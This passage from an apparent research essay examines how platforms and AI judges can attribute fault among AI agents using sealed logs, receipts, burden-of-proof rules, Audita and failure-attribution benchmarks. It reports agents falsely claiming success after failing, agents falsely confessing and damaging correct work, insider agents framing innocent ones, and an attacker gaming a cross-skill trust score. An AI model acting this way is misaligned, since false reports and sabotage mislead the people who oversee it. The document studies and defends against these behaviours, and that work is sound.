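An operator that controls both the log and the sealing software can rewrite the whole history and seal it again. Anchoring prevents this by storing a fingerprint of the log where the operator can't change it. Without anchoring, a sealed log can still be useful to the agent's owner. *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) presents a system that keeps a sealed record of an agent's actions on the owner's own computer. The agent can't alter the record, but someone with full control of the computer can rewrite and reseal it. The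 seller's owner could use such a log to find out whether the agent had promised the phone twice, but the first buyer would have little reason to trust it.

Traders who have already agreed on a timestamping service or a public log can anchor their records there instead of on a blockchain. Bindschaedler and colleagues recommend a blockchain mainly for organisations with no intermediary that both trust. Both options are cheap. They estimate that anchoring 100,000 events in batches of 100 would cost $2.30 on a cheap network built on top of Ethereum. If the agent records one event per second and the operator anchors each batch without delay, an intruder could rewrite at most about the last 100 seconds of records.

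A seal shows that nobody has changed a record since it was sealed, but not that the record was true to begin with. If the seller's agent records the lie that the first buyer cancelled, sealing preserves it. The recorder also misses any action that bypasses it, and an intruder who takes over the machine can write false entries that the system will seal as usual.

Suppose e is 0.05, made up of a 0.04 chance that someone alters an innocent agent's record later and a 0.01 chance that the record is false from the start. A perfect seal prevents only the later alterations, so e falls to 0.01 and the cap rises from 20 to 100. That still isn't enough to reach a threshold of 0.91 when only 5% of agents are defectors.

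Someone other than the accused agent could create the record, to reduce the risk of false entries. In *Notarized Agents*, Figuera (2026) proposes that whenever an agent uses an outside service, the service should sign a receipt for what it observed. The service encrypts the receipt so that only the agent's owner can read it, and posts it to a public log. An agent that falsifies its own log can't forge a matching receipt, because it doesn't have the service's key. In the phone market, the platform could issue a receipt each time the seller accepted an offer. Each receipt takes about half a kilobyte of storage and adds roughly half a millisecond of computing.

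The receipt contains the type of action, the time, whether the action succeeded, and hashes of what the agent sent and received. It proves that the holder of the service's key signed this description. Whether the description is true depends on the service, which in Figuera's scheme can be another agent. If the first buyer is a rival in disguise, its agent could sign a receipt falsely stating that the seller promised it the phone, and the signature would still be valid. The platform could guard against this by accepting a receipt as proof of a promise only if it also contains the seller's signature, much as PeerReview requires the sender's signature on each received message.

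A stolen access token, which identifies an agent to a service, causes the same trouble as a stolen key. The thief could use it to accept a second offer in the agent's name, and an honest platform would sign a receipt for the acceptance. So receipts make it much harder for an agent to hide what it did, but they protect it less well from being framed.

Figuera acknowledges other gaps. An agent that acts without calling any service leaves no receipts. A public log that holds twenty matching receipts might return only ten, and each of the ten would pass every check. Services also have little reason to issue receipts, and none had adopted the scheme when Figuera wrote in May 2026. A judge would also need the owner's help to read the receipts, because only the owner can decrypt them, and the owner of a dishonest agent may refuse. A platform that issues receipts for its own transactions could avoid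 this problem by keeping a readable copy.

### The Post Office's Horizon records

Seals would not have protected the people whom British courts convicted on evidence from Horizon, the Post Office's accounting system, because sealing the accounts would have preserved the errors in them. Horizon, which Fujitsu supplied, recorded transactions at local branches from 1999. Software errors sometimes made it look as if money was missing, and the Post Office treated these shortfalls as signs of theft or false accounting by sub-postmasters, the self-employed people who ran the branches.

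According to the government, courts convicted more than 900 people in such cases, and the Post Office brought about 700 of the prosecutions. In July 2025, the public inquiry under Sir Wyn Williams put the number of convictions at about 1,000.

Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required a party relying on a computer record in an English criminal trial to show that the computer was working properly. The Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, considered this requirement impractical, and Parliament repealed the section in 1999. Courts then applied an older presumption that a machine was working correctly unless there was evidence that it wasn't. A sub-postmaster who disputed a shortfall therefore needed evidence of a fault, but the Post Office and Fujitsu held most of the information about Horizon's faults.

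Custody of the records was poor too. In 2019, the High Court found that Fujitsu staff could change branch accounts remotely without the sub-postmaster's knowledge, and that software errors could cause false shortfalls. In 2021, the Court of Appeal overturned 39 convictions that had depended on Horizon data, with no independent evidence that money was missing. Parliament passed a law in May 2024 that quashed most of the remaining convictions in England, Wales and Northern Ireland, and the Scottish Parliament passed its own soon afterwards.

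When theft is rare, even a rare software fault can account for most of the apparent thefts. For example, if thieves ran 50 of 10,000 branches and the software created a false shortfall at 1% of the honest ones, a court that presumed the software correct would convict about 100 honest sub-postmasters and at most 50 thieves.

The presumption was still in force in January 2025, when the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on whether to change it. A marketplace that treats its own log as correct until a seller proves otherwise applies much the same presumption. Like the Post Office, it may hold most of the evidence the seller would need.

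## Who carries the burden of proof when the record is incomplete

The sub-postmasters had to explain shortfalls in accounts whose faults only the Post Office and Fujitsu could investigate. Lawyers would say the sub-postmasters carried a burden of production, the duty to produce evidence on a point or lose on that point. The burden of persuasion is separate, and the side that carries it loses if the judge is still undecided after hearing everything. It usually stays with the accuser throughout a case, while the burden of production can shift between the two sides.

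In the phone case, the first buyer starts with both burdens. It submits the seller's two signed acceptances for one listing. If the seller stays silent, the judge may well convict, so the seller now has to produce something, such as the serial number of a second phone or the buyer's cancellation. That evidence only has to raise a real doubt, and the buyer loses if the judge can't resolve it. English courts and most American ones treat self-defence this way. The defendant points to some evidence of an attack, and the prosecution must then disprove self-defence beyond reasonable doubt. Ohio made defendants prove self-defence until 2019, which the US Supreme Court had allowed in *Martin v. Ohio* (1987).

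Shifting the burden of production helps only if honest agents can meet it. Among the 1,000 reported sellers in the first example, 90 defectors and 90 honest sellers had a record of two accepted offers, so convictions based on that record alone would be correct half the time. Suppose the judge asks all 180 to explain, and 84 of the honest sellers and 9 of the defectors answer convincingly. The judge convicts the other 87, of whom 81 are defectors, so 93% of its convictions are correct. If the platform deletes messages after a week and only 45 honest sellers can answer, the judge convicts 81 defectors and 45 honest sellers, and 64% of its convictions are correct. A platform should therefore hand over its own records before it asks a seller to explain.

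### Messages that never arrive

Suppose the seller promises to send a tracking number by Friday, and the buyer reports that none came. The seller may not have sent it, the network may have lost it, or the buyer may have received it and be lying. The judge sees the same empty record in all three cases.

Blockchain designers met this problem when they tried to let small devices use a chain without downloading all of it. These devices, called light clients, read only a short header for each block and rely on larger computers to check the block's data and publish proof of any fraud. But a dishonest block producer can publish the header and withhold the data. Feist (2019), in *Primer on data availability checks*, explains why raising an alarm about missing data doesn't solve this. If the data is there by the time others look, they can't tell whether the producer uploaded it late or the alarm was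 false, so the system can't fairly punish either party.

The solution Feist describes makes the accusation unnecessary. The producer expands the block with an erasure code, which adds redundant pieces so that, for example, any half of all the pieces can rebuild the block. Each light client requests pieces at random. If fewer than half are available, the chance that 100 requests all succeed is below 1 in 10³⁰. A marketplace could similarly count the tracking number as sent only when it appears on a board that both traders can read, and hold the buyer's payment until then. The seller would bear the risk of the board failing, but the judge would no longer have to rely on one buyer's word.

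A system sometimes has to penalise someone for missing messages when it is unclear who is at fault. Ethereum's validators must vote regularly, and when votes are missing, the absent validators may be offline or a hostile majority may be blocking them. *One-message Casper FFG Incentives*, a discussion among the designers, favours penalising both sides at first, in a way that minimises the largest griefing factor. A griefing factor is the loss an attacker can inflict on others for each dollar it gives up.

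The same idea applies to the tracking number. Suppose the platform charges the seller s and the buyer b whenever a message is missing. A buyer who falsely denies receiving the message loses b and makes the seller lose s. A seller who never sends it loses s and makes the buyer lose b. The griefing factors are therefore s/b and b/s, and the larger one is smallest when the charges are equal.

Both sides share the cost of a short stall, but if it lasts beyond a set time, the proposal shifts the cost to the validators that seem offline, which lose more and more until they have nothing left. If a majority was actually blocking honest validators' votes, those validators would then need users to step in and change the chain's rules.

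Charging both sides equally doesn't protect honest agents from a rival that can afford the charges. *Discouragement Attacks* describes attackers who cut honest validators' revenue until they leave, which raises the attackers' revenue. A large seller could do the same to small sellers by posing as a buyer and denying that it received their messages.

*Accountable Liveness* (Lewis-Pye, Neu and colleagues, 2025) shows that silence can prove guilt under some conditions in networks where every node should hear from every other. Whenever the network fails to make progress, each node blames the nodes whose expected messages it didn't receive. When messages arrive on time, no honest node blames another, so if most nodes are honest, a majority can't blame an honest node. If messages arrive on time in more than half of the periods, and a majority blames the same node in more than half of the periods,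 then at least one period must meet both conditions, and the node is guilty.

This simple rule never blames an honest node, but it can miss every culprit. Lewis-Pye and colleagues refine it by setting aside some of the periods in which the network may have failed, so that a stall exposes at least one culprit. With 300 nodes, up to 120 of them adversaries, and a network that fails at most a fifth of the time, their formula guarantees that the full method identifies close to 90 adversaries. They also prove that no protocol with the usual safety guarantees can identify culprits after a stall if adversaries make up half the nodes or the network fails half the time. Contradictory signatures, by contrast, can expose culprits even when all but two nodes are adversaries. A survey of such protocols, *SoK* (2026), adds that the method needs longer rounds, so that an honest node can work out which messages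 the others had received and therefore which votes they should have cast.

This is hard to apply to the phone seller, because only one buyer receives the tracking number, so there is no majority to consult. Even if the platform made sellers post tracking numbers to everyone, one missing post would not be enough to convict.

### Evidence that someone deleted

If the judge acquits whenever a record is missing, guilty agents will delete their own records, and if it convicts, rivals will delete the records of honest agents. A missing record can therefore be evidence of different things, depending on who could have deleted it and how the judge treats gaps. The figures in the table are all invented, including the 2% of records destroyed by accident.

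| Who deletes records | Missing for defectors | Missing for honest agents | Likelihood ratio of a gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of defectors | 51% | 2% | 25.5 |
| Half of defectors, and rivals target 10% of honest agents | 51% | 11.8% | 4.3 |
| No defectors, but rivals target 10% of honest agents | 2% | 11.8% | 0.17 |

The last row shows what could happen once a judge starts to convict because records are missing. Defectors stop deleting their own records but rivals keep deleting the records of others, so a missing record becomes evidence of innocence. The judge can prevent this only if rivals have no way to delete the records.

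When someone destroys evidence, a court may draw an adverse inference, assuming that the evidence would have hurt that person's case. In *Armory v Delamirie* (1722), a chimney sweep's boy found a jewel and took it to a goldsmith, whose apprentice removed the stones and wouldn't return them. The court told the jury to assume that the missing stones were the finest that would fit the setting unless the goldsmith produced the jewel. Since 2015, Rule 37(e) of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure has limited this inference for electronic records. A judge may tell a jury to presume that a lost record was unfavourable to the party that lost it only after finding that the party meant to deprive the other side of it. If the party was merely careless, the judge can only repair the harm to the other side's case.

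The goldsmith was like a seller whose owner holds the only copy of its log. An adverse inference against that seller is reasonable if the platform had told the owner to keep the log. The inference makes no sense if the platform deleted the first buyer's cancellation, or if an intruder could have deleted it. Even in the most favourable row of the table, a gap in the record shouldn't settle the case. If 5% of agents are defectors, a likelihood ratio of 25.5 raises the probability of defection to only 57%, and a conviction needs 91%.

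### Retaliation and who must prove the provocation

A record can include everything a provoked agent did and still mislead because it omits the provocation. The economist Robert Sugden (1986) dealt with justified retaliation in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma by giving each player a standing. Players begin in good standing and lose it by defecting without justification. Defecting against a player in bad standing is justified if the defector's own standing is good. A player who has lost good standing regains it by cooperating.

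Contrite tit-for-tat cooperates unless it is in good standing and its partner is not. Suppose A defects by mistake in round 3. In round 4, B defects in return and keeps its good standing, while A cooperates and regains its own. Both cooperate from round 5 on. Under ordinary tit-for-tat, where each player copies the other's last move, A's mistake would start endless retaliation. The anthropologist Robert Boyd (1989) showed that contrite tit-for-tat can be evolutionarily stable when players sometimes make mistakes, meaning that rare rival strategies can't displace it.

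Standing works much less well when players disagree about what happened, because one misread act can start a quarrel, as it did in Hilbe and colleagues' model. It needs a record that both sides accept, or a judge who can establish who defected first.

When an accused agent says it was retaliating, an AI judge could apply the burden-of-proof rule for self-defence. The accused would have to identify the act that provoked it, and the accuser would then have to show that the act never happened or didn't justify the response. If the earlier act is in the platform's log, the accused only has to point to it. The judge should also check that the accused retaliated against the agent that provoked it. If A cheats B, that doesn't excuse B for cheating C, and under Sugden's rules B's excuse for retaliating against A ends once A has made amends.

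A private cancellation is harder to deal with. If the judge accepts an unsigned screenshot, any real defector can fake one. Requiring a signed message prevents this, but a seller provoked by an unsigned cancellation would then lose. The platform can place part of the burden on the buyer, because the buyer should have a copy of the conversation. It could require every accuser to submit all its signed messages with the accused and declare that there are no others. If a provoker left out a signed cancellation, the seller could produce it to prove the declaration false. A careful provoker would cancel without signing, so the platform would still need the rule that only a signed release frees the seller.

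### Agents with no history

A newcomer has no record, and an agent that has just abandoned a bad name looks the same. Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick (2001), in "The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms", studied a large population of players who meet at random, sometimes make mistakes and can change their names for free. Cooperation can survive if newcomers accept poor treatment from established players before they are treated well. Friedman and Resnick proved that no other equilibrium sustains significantly more cooperation. Letting people change names freely therefore means that some honest newcomers will be mistreated.

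If a seller gains $200 by cheating on a phone sale and a new account is free, the seller can keep cheating under new names unless starting over as a newcomer costs more than $200. The market could impose that cost as dues on newcomers, such as low prices, delayed payments or small orders. An honest seller accepts these terms once, while a cheat has to accept them after every name change. Friedman and Resnick also considered an entry fee, which lets the market trust newcomers at once but excludes those who expect to earn little. Their third option is to give each person one free pseudonym that can't be replaced, and they describe a cryptographic method for issuing these without revealing who owns which.

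None of this is a reason to convict a newcomer more readily. Dues limit how much others risk on it and, unlike a conviction, don't imply that it broke an agreement. Former cheats may well be more common among newcomers than among established sellers, but convicting a newcomer on that basis has all the problems of convicting from group statistics. A judge can presume that a newcomer is innocent of a particular accusation while buyers still decline to send it $2,000 in advance.

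An agent that is new to one kind of work may have a long record in another. Xia and Wang (2026), in *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?*, study platforms that estimate an agent's ability at one skill partly from its results in related skills. They used the published results of 14 agents on AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in simulated apps, and added an invented attacker that completed easy note-taking tasks perfectly but could not do tasks in a phone app.

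Their estimate is a weighted average in which each note-taking result counts one-tenth as much as a phone result. With n perfect note-taking results and no phone results, the attacker's estimated ability at phone tasks is

(0.1 × n × 1)/(0.1 × n) = 1.

The n cancels, so a single easy task gives the attacker a perfect score, and the platform sends the attacker all the phone work. The platform's regret, the gap in true ability between the best agent and the one it chose, rose from 0 to 0.9357. Limiting how much easy work an agent could count, capping the borrowed evidence, and learning from the data how closely the skills were related didn't help. Regret fell back to 0 when Xia and Wang made the platform ignore borrowed evidence unless the agent had attempted at least one phone task.

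An attacker can get past the requirement by deliberately failing one phone task and then completing 64 note-taking tasks. After two or more failures, 64 note-taking tasks weren't enough, and Xia and Wang tested no larger number. Their formula implies that 128 would make up for two failures, since only the ratio of easy successes to failures matters. That could take little effort if software does the easy tasks. They don't claim to stop an attacker that creates many identities, and their method needs results that a program can check, which excludes customer ratings. All 14 real agents had attempted every skill, so the experiment doesn't show how much work the requirement would create for an honest agent that was new to a skill.

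### Audita and the difference between involvement and culpability

*Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) presents the most developed attempt to judge from an incomplete record, a system for groups of AI agents and robots. Suppose a planning agent sends a cart through a factory corridor. A sensor reports a person there, and a supervising agent has a registered duty to halt the cart but sends nothing. The cart hits the person. The system has to determine who caused the accident and whether anyone is to blame.

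Every message carries its author's signature and states the intended effect, such as moving the cart. It also cites the earlier messages that prompted it, so an agent can't later deny what it was acting on. Recipients sign receipts, and a recorder seals the messages in batches. Audita then divides the messages into certified ones that pass every check, suspect ones that fail a check, and missing ones whose fingerprints survive in seals, receipts or citations. It bases findings of guilt only on certified messages.

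To assess causation, Audita first discards any command whose effect never reached the accident, such as one that another agent cancelled in time. It then looks for the smallest sets of acts and omissions whose reversal would have prevented the harm. In the incidents that Du and Chen tested, an agent's degree of responsibility is 1 divided by the size of the smallest such set that includes one of its acts or omissions. If two planners each send a command that would have caused the accident by itself, both commands must be removed to prevent it, so each planner gets 1/2. In the corridor, either cancelling the route or sending the halt would have prevented the harm, so the planner and the supervisor each get 1. The degrees needn't add up to 1. Audita reports a cause only if rerunning the events with that cause reversed removes the harm or makes it sufficiently less likely.

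An agent that caused harm isn't necessarily to blame. Audita also checks whether the agent broke a duty that someone had registered:

| | Contributed to the harm | Did not contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Broke a registered duty | Culpable | Reported for the breach, cleared of the harm |
| Kept its duties | Involved, not culpable | Cleared |

The planner is involved, but the supervisor is culpable. Audita decides whether an agent broke a duty using only the agent's own certified messages, any required messages it failed to send, and the information it had received. Other agents' statements about the agent do not count as evidence against it.

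### How an insider can make an innocent agent a cause

Audita needs the second test because a dishonest agent with a valid key can make an innocent agent a true cause of harm. Du and Chen describe an attacker that issues a harmful command only after the victim sends an ordinary message, which the command cites. The harm would not have happened without the victim's message, so the victim's degree of responsibility is 1. Nobody has forged anything, and an honest rerun confirms the result.

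Their second attack is subtler. Suppose the attacker's usual plan would have sent a second cart through the corridor, guaranteeing a collision whatever the victim did. The attacker leaves that cart out, and the collision still happens. Leaving out the cart didn't cause the collision, but it made the collision depend on the victim's choice of route, which was proper.

In both cases the victim fulfilled its duties, so Audita finds it involved but not culpable. Du and Chen prove that this holds for any group of dishonest insiders. Audita can also compare what the attacker did with a standard policy registered for the attacker in advance. If the victim would not have been a cause had the attacker followed that policy, Audita issues a certificate that names the attacker and grades its part in shifting the blame.

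This protection depends on how the duties are written, so whoever writes them decides much of who is to blame. If the marketplace registers a duty not to accept a second offer while the first one stands, the provoked seller has broken it and would be culpable under Audita if the second acceptance caused the buyer's loss. A duty with an exception for recorded cancellations would protect the seller, but only if the buyer cancelled on the record. Du and Chen found that changing the standard of duty while keeping the causal facts the same reversed the finding of culpability in 69.8% of cases.

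Audita also won't convict an agent that followed all its duties but gave a wrong answer that caused harm. Du and Chen prove that no judge limited to the record can both clear every agent that followed its duties and catch every harmful wrong answer, because some harmful wrong answers are honest mistakes by agents that followed their duties.

### How Audita treats deleted messages

When someone deletes a sealed message, its fingerprint and the name of its author survive. Audita calculates each agent's responsibility under every version of the missing evidence that fits the rest of the record, and reports the lowest and highest values. If someone deletes one of the two planners' commands, the other planner's responsibility changes from exactly 1/2 to a range from 1/2 to 1. That planner may have been the only cause, but the surviving evidence still proves a responsibility of only 1/2.

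Deletion can't raise the lower end of the range for an agent whose own messages are all certified. If a guilty agent deletes evidence against itself, the lower end of its range may fall, but the upper end stays at least as high as the level the original record proved. The report also marks the evidence as missing, so the agent's guilt is flagged as uncertain and the agent isn't acquitted.

The flag identifies who wrote the missing message, not who deleted it. A framer can therefore delete the seller's messages and have the missing evidence listed under the seller's name, so a judge that treated the flag as an admission of guilt would reward the framer. If a platform convicts only on the lower end of the range, the accuser bears the burden of persuasion, but a guilty agent can still escape by deleting enough messages. To discourage that, the platform could register a separate duty for agents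 to keep copies of their own messages, with a smaller sanction for breaking it.

### Three assumptions and the experiments

Audita's guarantees rest on three assumptions:

- An auditor can rerun the agents exactly. With models that give varying replies, each rerun supplies only statistical evidence.
- Agents influence one another only through recorded messages.
- Nobody steals a signing key, although the rightful owners may be as dishonest as they like.

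Another weakness is that a lost message can look like an omission. Receipts can show that the sensor's warning reached the supervisor, but if the network then loses the supervisor's halt on its way to the recorder, the record looks the same as if the supervisor had sent nothing. In the omission tests, the supervisors had in fact sent nothing.

Du and Chen first tested Audita on groups of language models solving school mathematics problems. Each group had a planner, three solvers, an aggregator that combined the solvers' answers, and a verifier. Du and Chen then introduced faults. The table shows the average total difference between each method's responsibility scores and the true ones.

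| Method | Error |
|---|---|
| A language model names one culprit | 0.589 |
| Reverse one act at a time | 0.408 |
| Shapley values, which average each agent's contribution over all possible groupings | 0.223 |
| Audita without duties | 0.408 |
| Audita, given the correct answers | 0.170 |
| Audita, not given the correct answers | 0.159 |

The "true" scores come from the same theory of responsibility and duty that Audita applies. Under that theory, at least 95% of the failures had more than one responsible agent, so a method that names one culprit couldn't do well. The results support Audita as a way to calculate responsibility on that theory, but they can't show that the theory is right. With the smallest model tested, Shapley values had a lower error than Audita (0.041 against 0.111).

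The second set of tests used simulated factory accidents, with structures mostly drawn from 42 public records of robot accidents. Audita assigned responsibility exactly right in all 579 harmful incidents of a varied sample. In 300 accidents that nobody had caused, it blamed nobody, while the language-model judge named a culprit every time, although its instructions allowed the answer "NONE". The judge ran on Qwen2.5-72B, a model from 2024, and newer models may answer "NONE" more often.

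Forged messages didn't change Audita's verdicts, but they framed an innocent agent in all 450 trials that used an unsigned copy of the same records. In another 450 trials with deleted evidence, the reported range always included the true value. In all 600 incidents involving insider attacks, the attack raised the innocent victim's responsibility to 1, but Audita never found the victim culpable and always named the attacker. In 330 attempts to shift the blame for the framing onto a third agent, Audita never convicted that agent. Du and Chen built these attacks from their own theorems, so an attacker with other ideas might do better.

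Moving 31% of the agents' coordination off the record hid 0.157 of responsibility on average, but Audita did not assign anyone too much blame in any of 1,200 trials. This lack of excessive blame may not hold for the provoked seller, because the message missing from the record is the one that would excuse it. The calculation also takes much longer as the number of acts that might have interacted to cause the harm grows, from about a second with eight acts to about a minute with fourteen.

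Much of Audita's advantage disappears when nobody can rerun the events. Du and Chen tested a version without signatures or reruns on 184 stored logs of failures. It named the responsible agent 40.8% of the time, compared with 41.3% to 51.1% for language-model judges. A marketplace where traders bring their own agents often won't be able to rerun events, because it can't make a seller's owner hand over the model and its instructions.

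## Whether AI judges can apply the standard they are given

When nobody can rerun the events, a platform will probably ask a language model to read the record and decide who is at fault. The platform can tell this judge to convict only when the probability of defection is above 0.91, but that won't protect innocent agents if half the agents it gives a probability of 0.95 are innocent. Researchers have tested parts of this problem by giving language models cases with known answers and counting the mistakes.

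### Naming the agent at fault

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduces Who&When, a benchmark of 184 failures in 127 systems of cooperating LLM agents. Three experts marked the agent responsible for each failure and the step where it made the decisive error. The decisive error is the earliest one that, if corrected, would have led to success once the later steps adjusted.

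The researchers tried three ways of using a language model as the judge. The model read the whole log at once, read it step by step until it found a mistake, or repeatedly chose which half of the log contained the mistake. The best accuracy was 53.5% for naming the right agent and 14.2% for naming the right step.

Most of these failures were honest mistakes rather than defections, but a judge of defection also has to work out whose act did the harm. Even the best method blamed the wrong agent 46.5% of the time. Because the judge had to name an agent in every case, each wrong answer was both a false conviction and a missed detection.

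Results improved in 2026, partly because judges had better records. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides complete logs of 220 failures, including the instructions and messages each agent received. Who&When's logs contain only what the agents produced.

| What the judge had | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' outputs only, and the task's correct answer | 54% | 17% |
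| Complete log and the correct answer | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| Complete log, the correct answer and reruns | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| Complete log without the correct answer | 59.1% | 26.1% |

The last row is closest to a dispute between traders, where nobody gives the judge the right answer. The models that Chen and colleagues compared, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o, are no longer the strongest, so newer ones may do better. But the judges were nearly twice as accurate in identifying the step when they could see what each agent had been told, and a better model can't recover a message that is missing from the log.

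The two benchmarks also assign blame differently. Suppose one agent invents a fact and a fact-checking agent lets it through. Under Who&When's rule, the first agent is responsible because its error came earlier. Chen and colleagues blame the checker because the group could still have recovered until the checker failed. A judge trained on one benchmark would therefore convict an agent that is not responsible under the other's rule, even if the judge read the log correctly.

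A judge also has to distinguish an agent that introduces an error from one that passes it on. In an example from *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026), a program correctly finds that Braintree and Honolulu are the birthplaces of US presidents that lie farthest apart. The next agent misreads this as Honolulu and Quincy, and the mistake reaches the final answer. The paper's method estimates which earlier step each decision relied on, then checks whether the agent used that source faithfully, misread it, repeated an existing error or repaired one. On 1,228 failed runs, it was the most accurate of eight methods, or tied for most accurate, at identifying the step at fault, and it beat reading the whole log at once by between 2.2 and 11.1 percentage points. The improvement came from checking how each agent had used what it received; knowing only which steps were connected gave mixed results.

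*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Kim et al., 2026) argues that low scores on such benchmarks reflect flaws in the benchmarks more than in the models. Many failures have several defensible causes, and a benchmark that accepts only one counts the others as errors. Three experts independently labeled every step of 289 logs, and they disagreed about which step caused the failure in up to about 60% of cases. In one example, an analyst faults an agent for writing code before searching the web, while another considers that order acceptable. When Kim and colleagues sampled a language model's answer several times, the answers covered many of the causes that different experts had named.

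This is a good defence of the models as debugging tools, where a list of possible causes is useful, but it is much less reassuring about a judge that must convict someone. If experts can't agree on who caused a failure, a verdict against one agent depends on which expert's view the judge shares. In and colleagues rank steps by the share of experts who consider them failures, and a platform could similarly sanction only acts that every reviewer condemns.

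### Convicting people whom courts acquitted

Who&When can't show whether a judge convicts too readily, because every case in it has a culprit. Criminal cases can. Jeong and Lee (2026), in *OBJECTION! Lawyer Agents Mitigate Guilty Bias in Legal Judgment Prediction*, assembled 3,412 judgments from South Korean criminal courts, including real acquittals, and asked language models for a verdict on the facts. Their main measure is the False Guilty Rate, the share of innocent defendants whom the model finds guilty:

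False Guilty Rate = innocent defendants found guilty / all innocent defendants.

A model that other researchers had trained for this task, partly on invented acquittals, found 82.93% of the acquitted defendants guilty. It convicted only 49.88% of the guilty ones, so in these cases its guilty verdict was, if anything, evidence of innocence. Jeong and Lee think it had learned to spot artificial cues in the invented cases. They attribute the wider tendency of models to find guilt to the texts that models learn from and judge, which usually present the facts as the prosecution does. A complaint on a trading platform is slanted the same way because the accuser writes it.

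Their remedy, OBJECTION, needs no further training. A model first decides whether the defendant committed the offence, then whether anything such as self-defence justified it, then whether the defendant was personally responsible. At each stage, the same model is also instructed to act as a defence lawyer and look for reasonable doubt. The judge then reconsiders its decision in light of the lawyer's argument. An acquittal at any stage ends the case.

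The table compares this method with two alternatives on the South Korean cases. The plain method asks the same three questions without a lawyer. In the debate method, which other researchers designed, several copies of the model discuss the case with no assigned sides.

| Model | Method | Innocent found guilty | Guilty cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Plain | 84.5% | 10.0% |
| | Debate | 43.0% | 5.3% |
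| | OBJECTION | 16.7% | 31.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Plain | 36.7% | 45.1% |
| | Debate | 7.7% | 70.7% |
| | OBJECTION | 46.4% | 19.1% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Plain | 90.2% | 1.2% |
| | Debate | 37.0% | 50.7% |
| | OBJECTION | 29.9% | 36.1% |

With Qwen, the defence lawyer cut false convictions by four-fifths but tripled the number of guilty defendants acquitted. With Llama, false convictions rose and fewer guilty defendants were acquitted. Debate had the lower False Guilty Rate with Llama on all three of Jeong and Lee's datasets, with Gemma on one of the two datasets of artificial acquittals, and with GPT-4.1-mini on the dataset of real acquittals. So a defence lawyer doesn't reliably make a judge more cautious, and a platform would have to test the combination of model and procedure it meant to use.

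Even the best row is far from Blackstone's standard under the cost formula. Suppose the Qwen judge, with its lawyer, tries 100 innocent and 100 guilty agents. It convicts about 17 of the innocent and clears about 31 of the guilty. If a false conviction is ten times as bad as a missed detection, these errors are as bad as 198 missed detections, while a judge that convicted nobody would miss 100. Using the judge with its lawyer is better than having no judge only for someone who considers a false conviction less than about four times as bad as a missed detection.

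These are small models, and the facts came from court documents rather than logs. Two larger commercial models from 2025, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, still found more than half of the acquitted defendants guilty under every method tried. It is unclear whether the leading models of late 2026 also lean toward guilty verdicts.

### Taking an agent's word for it

A judge that condemns too many innocent defendants can also be too trusting of an agent that sounds confident. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studies agents that announce success when they have failed. For example, an airline's agent might tell a customer that it has processed a refund when the airline's database contains no refund. In simulated airline and retail customer service, 45% to 48% of failed runs ended with a false claim of success.

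Advani gave five language models the transcripts and asked whether the agent had completed its task. He scored the answers by AUROC, here the chance that a judge rates a random false success as more suspicious than a random real one. Random guessing scores 0.5, and no judge scored above 0.65 under any of the instructions he tried, including a checklist and an instruction to work through the transcript turn by turn. Giving the judges the full task specification, which the agents had not seen, didn't help either.

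The judges were responding to the agents' tone. When Advani compared false successes with failures that the agent had admitted, the judges usually gave the admitted failure the worse rating. They rated the false success as the likelier failure in only 18% to 30% of pairs, although both agents had failed. A platform that lowered scores on the advice of these judges would punish agents for admitting mistakes and reward agents that hid them. The highest score, 0.64, came from Claude Sonnet 4.5 when Advani removed the agent's closing message.

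The problem persisted in a second set of tests, which removed the words and showed the judges only a list of the agent's actions in simulated apps. The judges tended to treat a long list as a sign of success, even if the agent had only looked things up and changed nothing. Advani told them that reading alone can't complete a task that requires a change. GPT-4o then improved from 0.39 to 0.54, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 got worse, from 0.37 to 0.27. The verifier in Ye and Steinhardt's simulations might have similar weaknesses.

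A much simpler program did better, scoring about 0.83 on customer-service tasks it had not seen in training. It counted words and phrases and learned from labelled examples which ones accompany false success. When it flagged the most suspicious 10% of runs, it caught 72% of the false successes, against 13% for the best language-model judge, but half of the flagged runs were false alarms. Such a flag has a likelihood ratio of about 13, which is enough to justify opening an investigation but far short of the 190 that a conviction required in the invented market. In a small test, rewriting admissions of failure in a confident style changed the verdicts of both the program and the judges in roughly a fifth to a quarter of cases.

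In telecom support, where the simulated customer could check the result independently, only 3% of failures ended in a false claim of success. Advani does not call this cause and effect, since only one setting allowed such checks and it produced just 15 false successes. If the pattern holds, letting the buyer confirm delivery would help more than having a better judge read the seller's account of it.

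### Why a confession proves little

An agent's admission of guilt can be false, even though it goes against the agent's interest and so seems safer to believe than a claim of success. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) found that agents often accept blame for things they didn't do. In each of the 365 tasks in its benchmark, CAVE-Bench, an agent's work is correct and supported by evidence in the workspace, but someone blames it for a later problem. The agent can't reach the system containing the fact that would settle the matter, so it should leave the work alone and ask for the missing evidence.

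In one task, a manager blames an approved security certificate for a fault on a website. GPT-5.6 Sol removed the certificate's link to the site, even though it recognised that no replacement existed and that removing the link would disable secure connections.

Across 14 recent models, the agent wholly or partly accepted the false accusation in 3.5% (Claude Sonnet 5) to 68.7% (Qwen-3.5-9B) of runs. Agents damaged correct work in 12.5% to 60.06% of runs. False confessions limit how much a confession can prove, just as the risk of falsified logs limits what a log can prove. The likelihood ratio of a confession can't exceed about 28 if an innocent agent confesses with probability 0.035, or about 1.5 if that probability is 0.687. If 5% of agents are defectors, a confession would raise the probability of guilt to at most 60% for the most resistant model and 7% for the least resistant.

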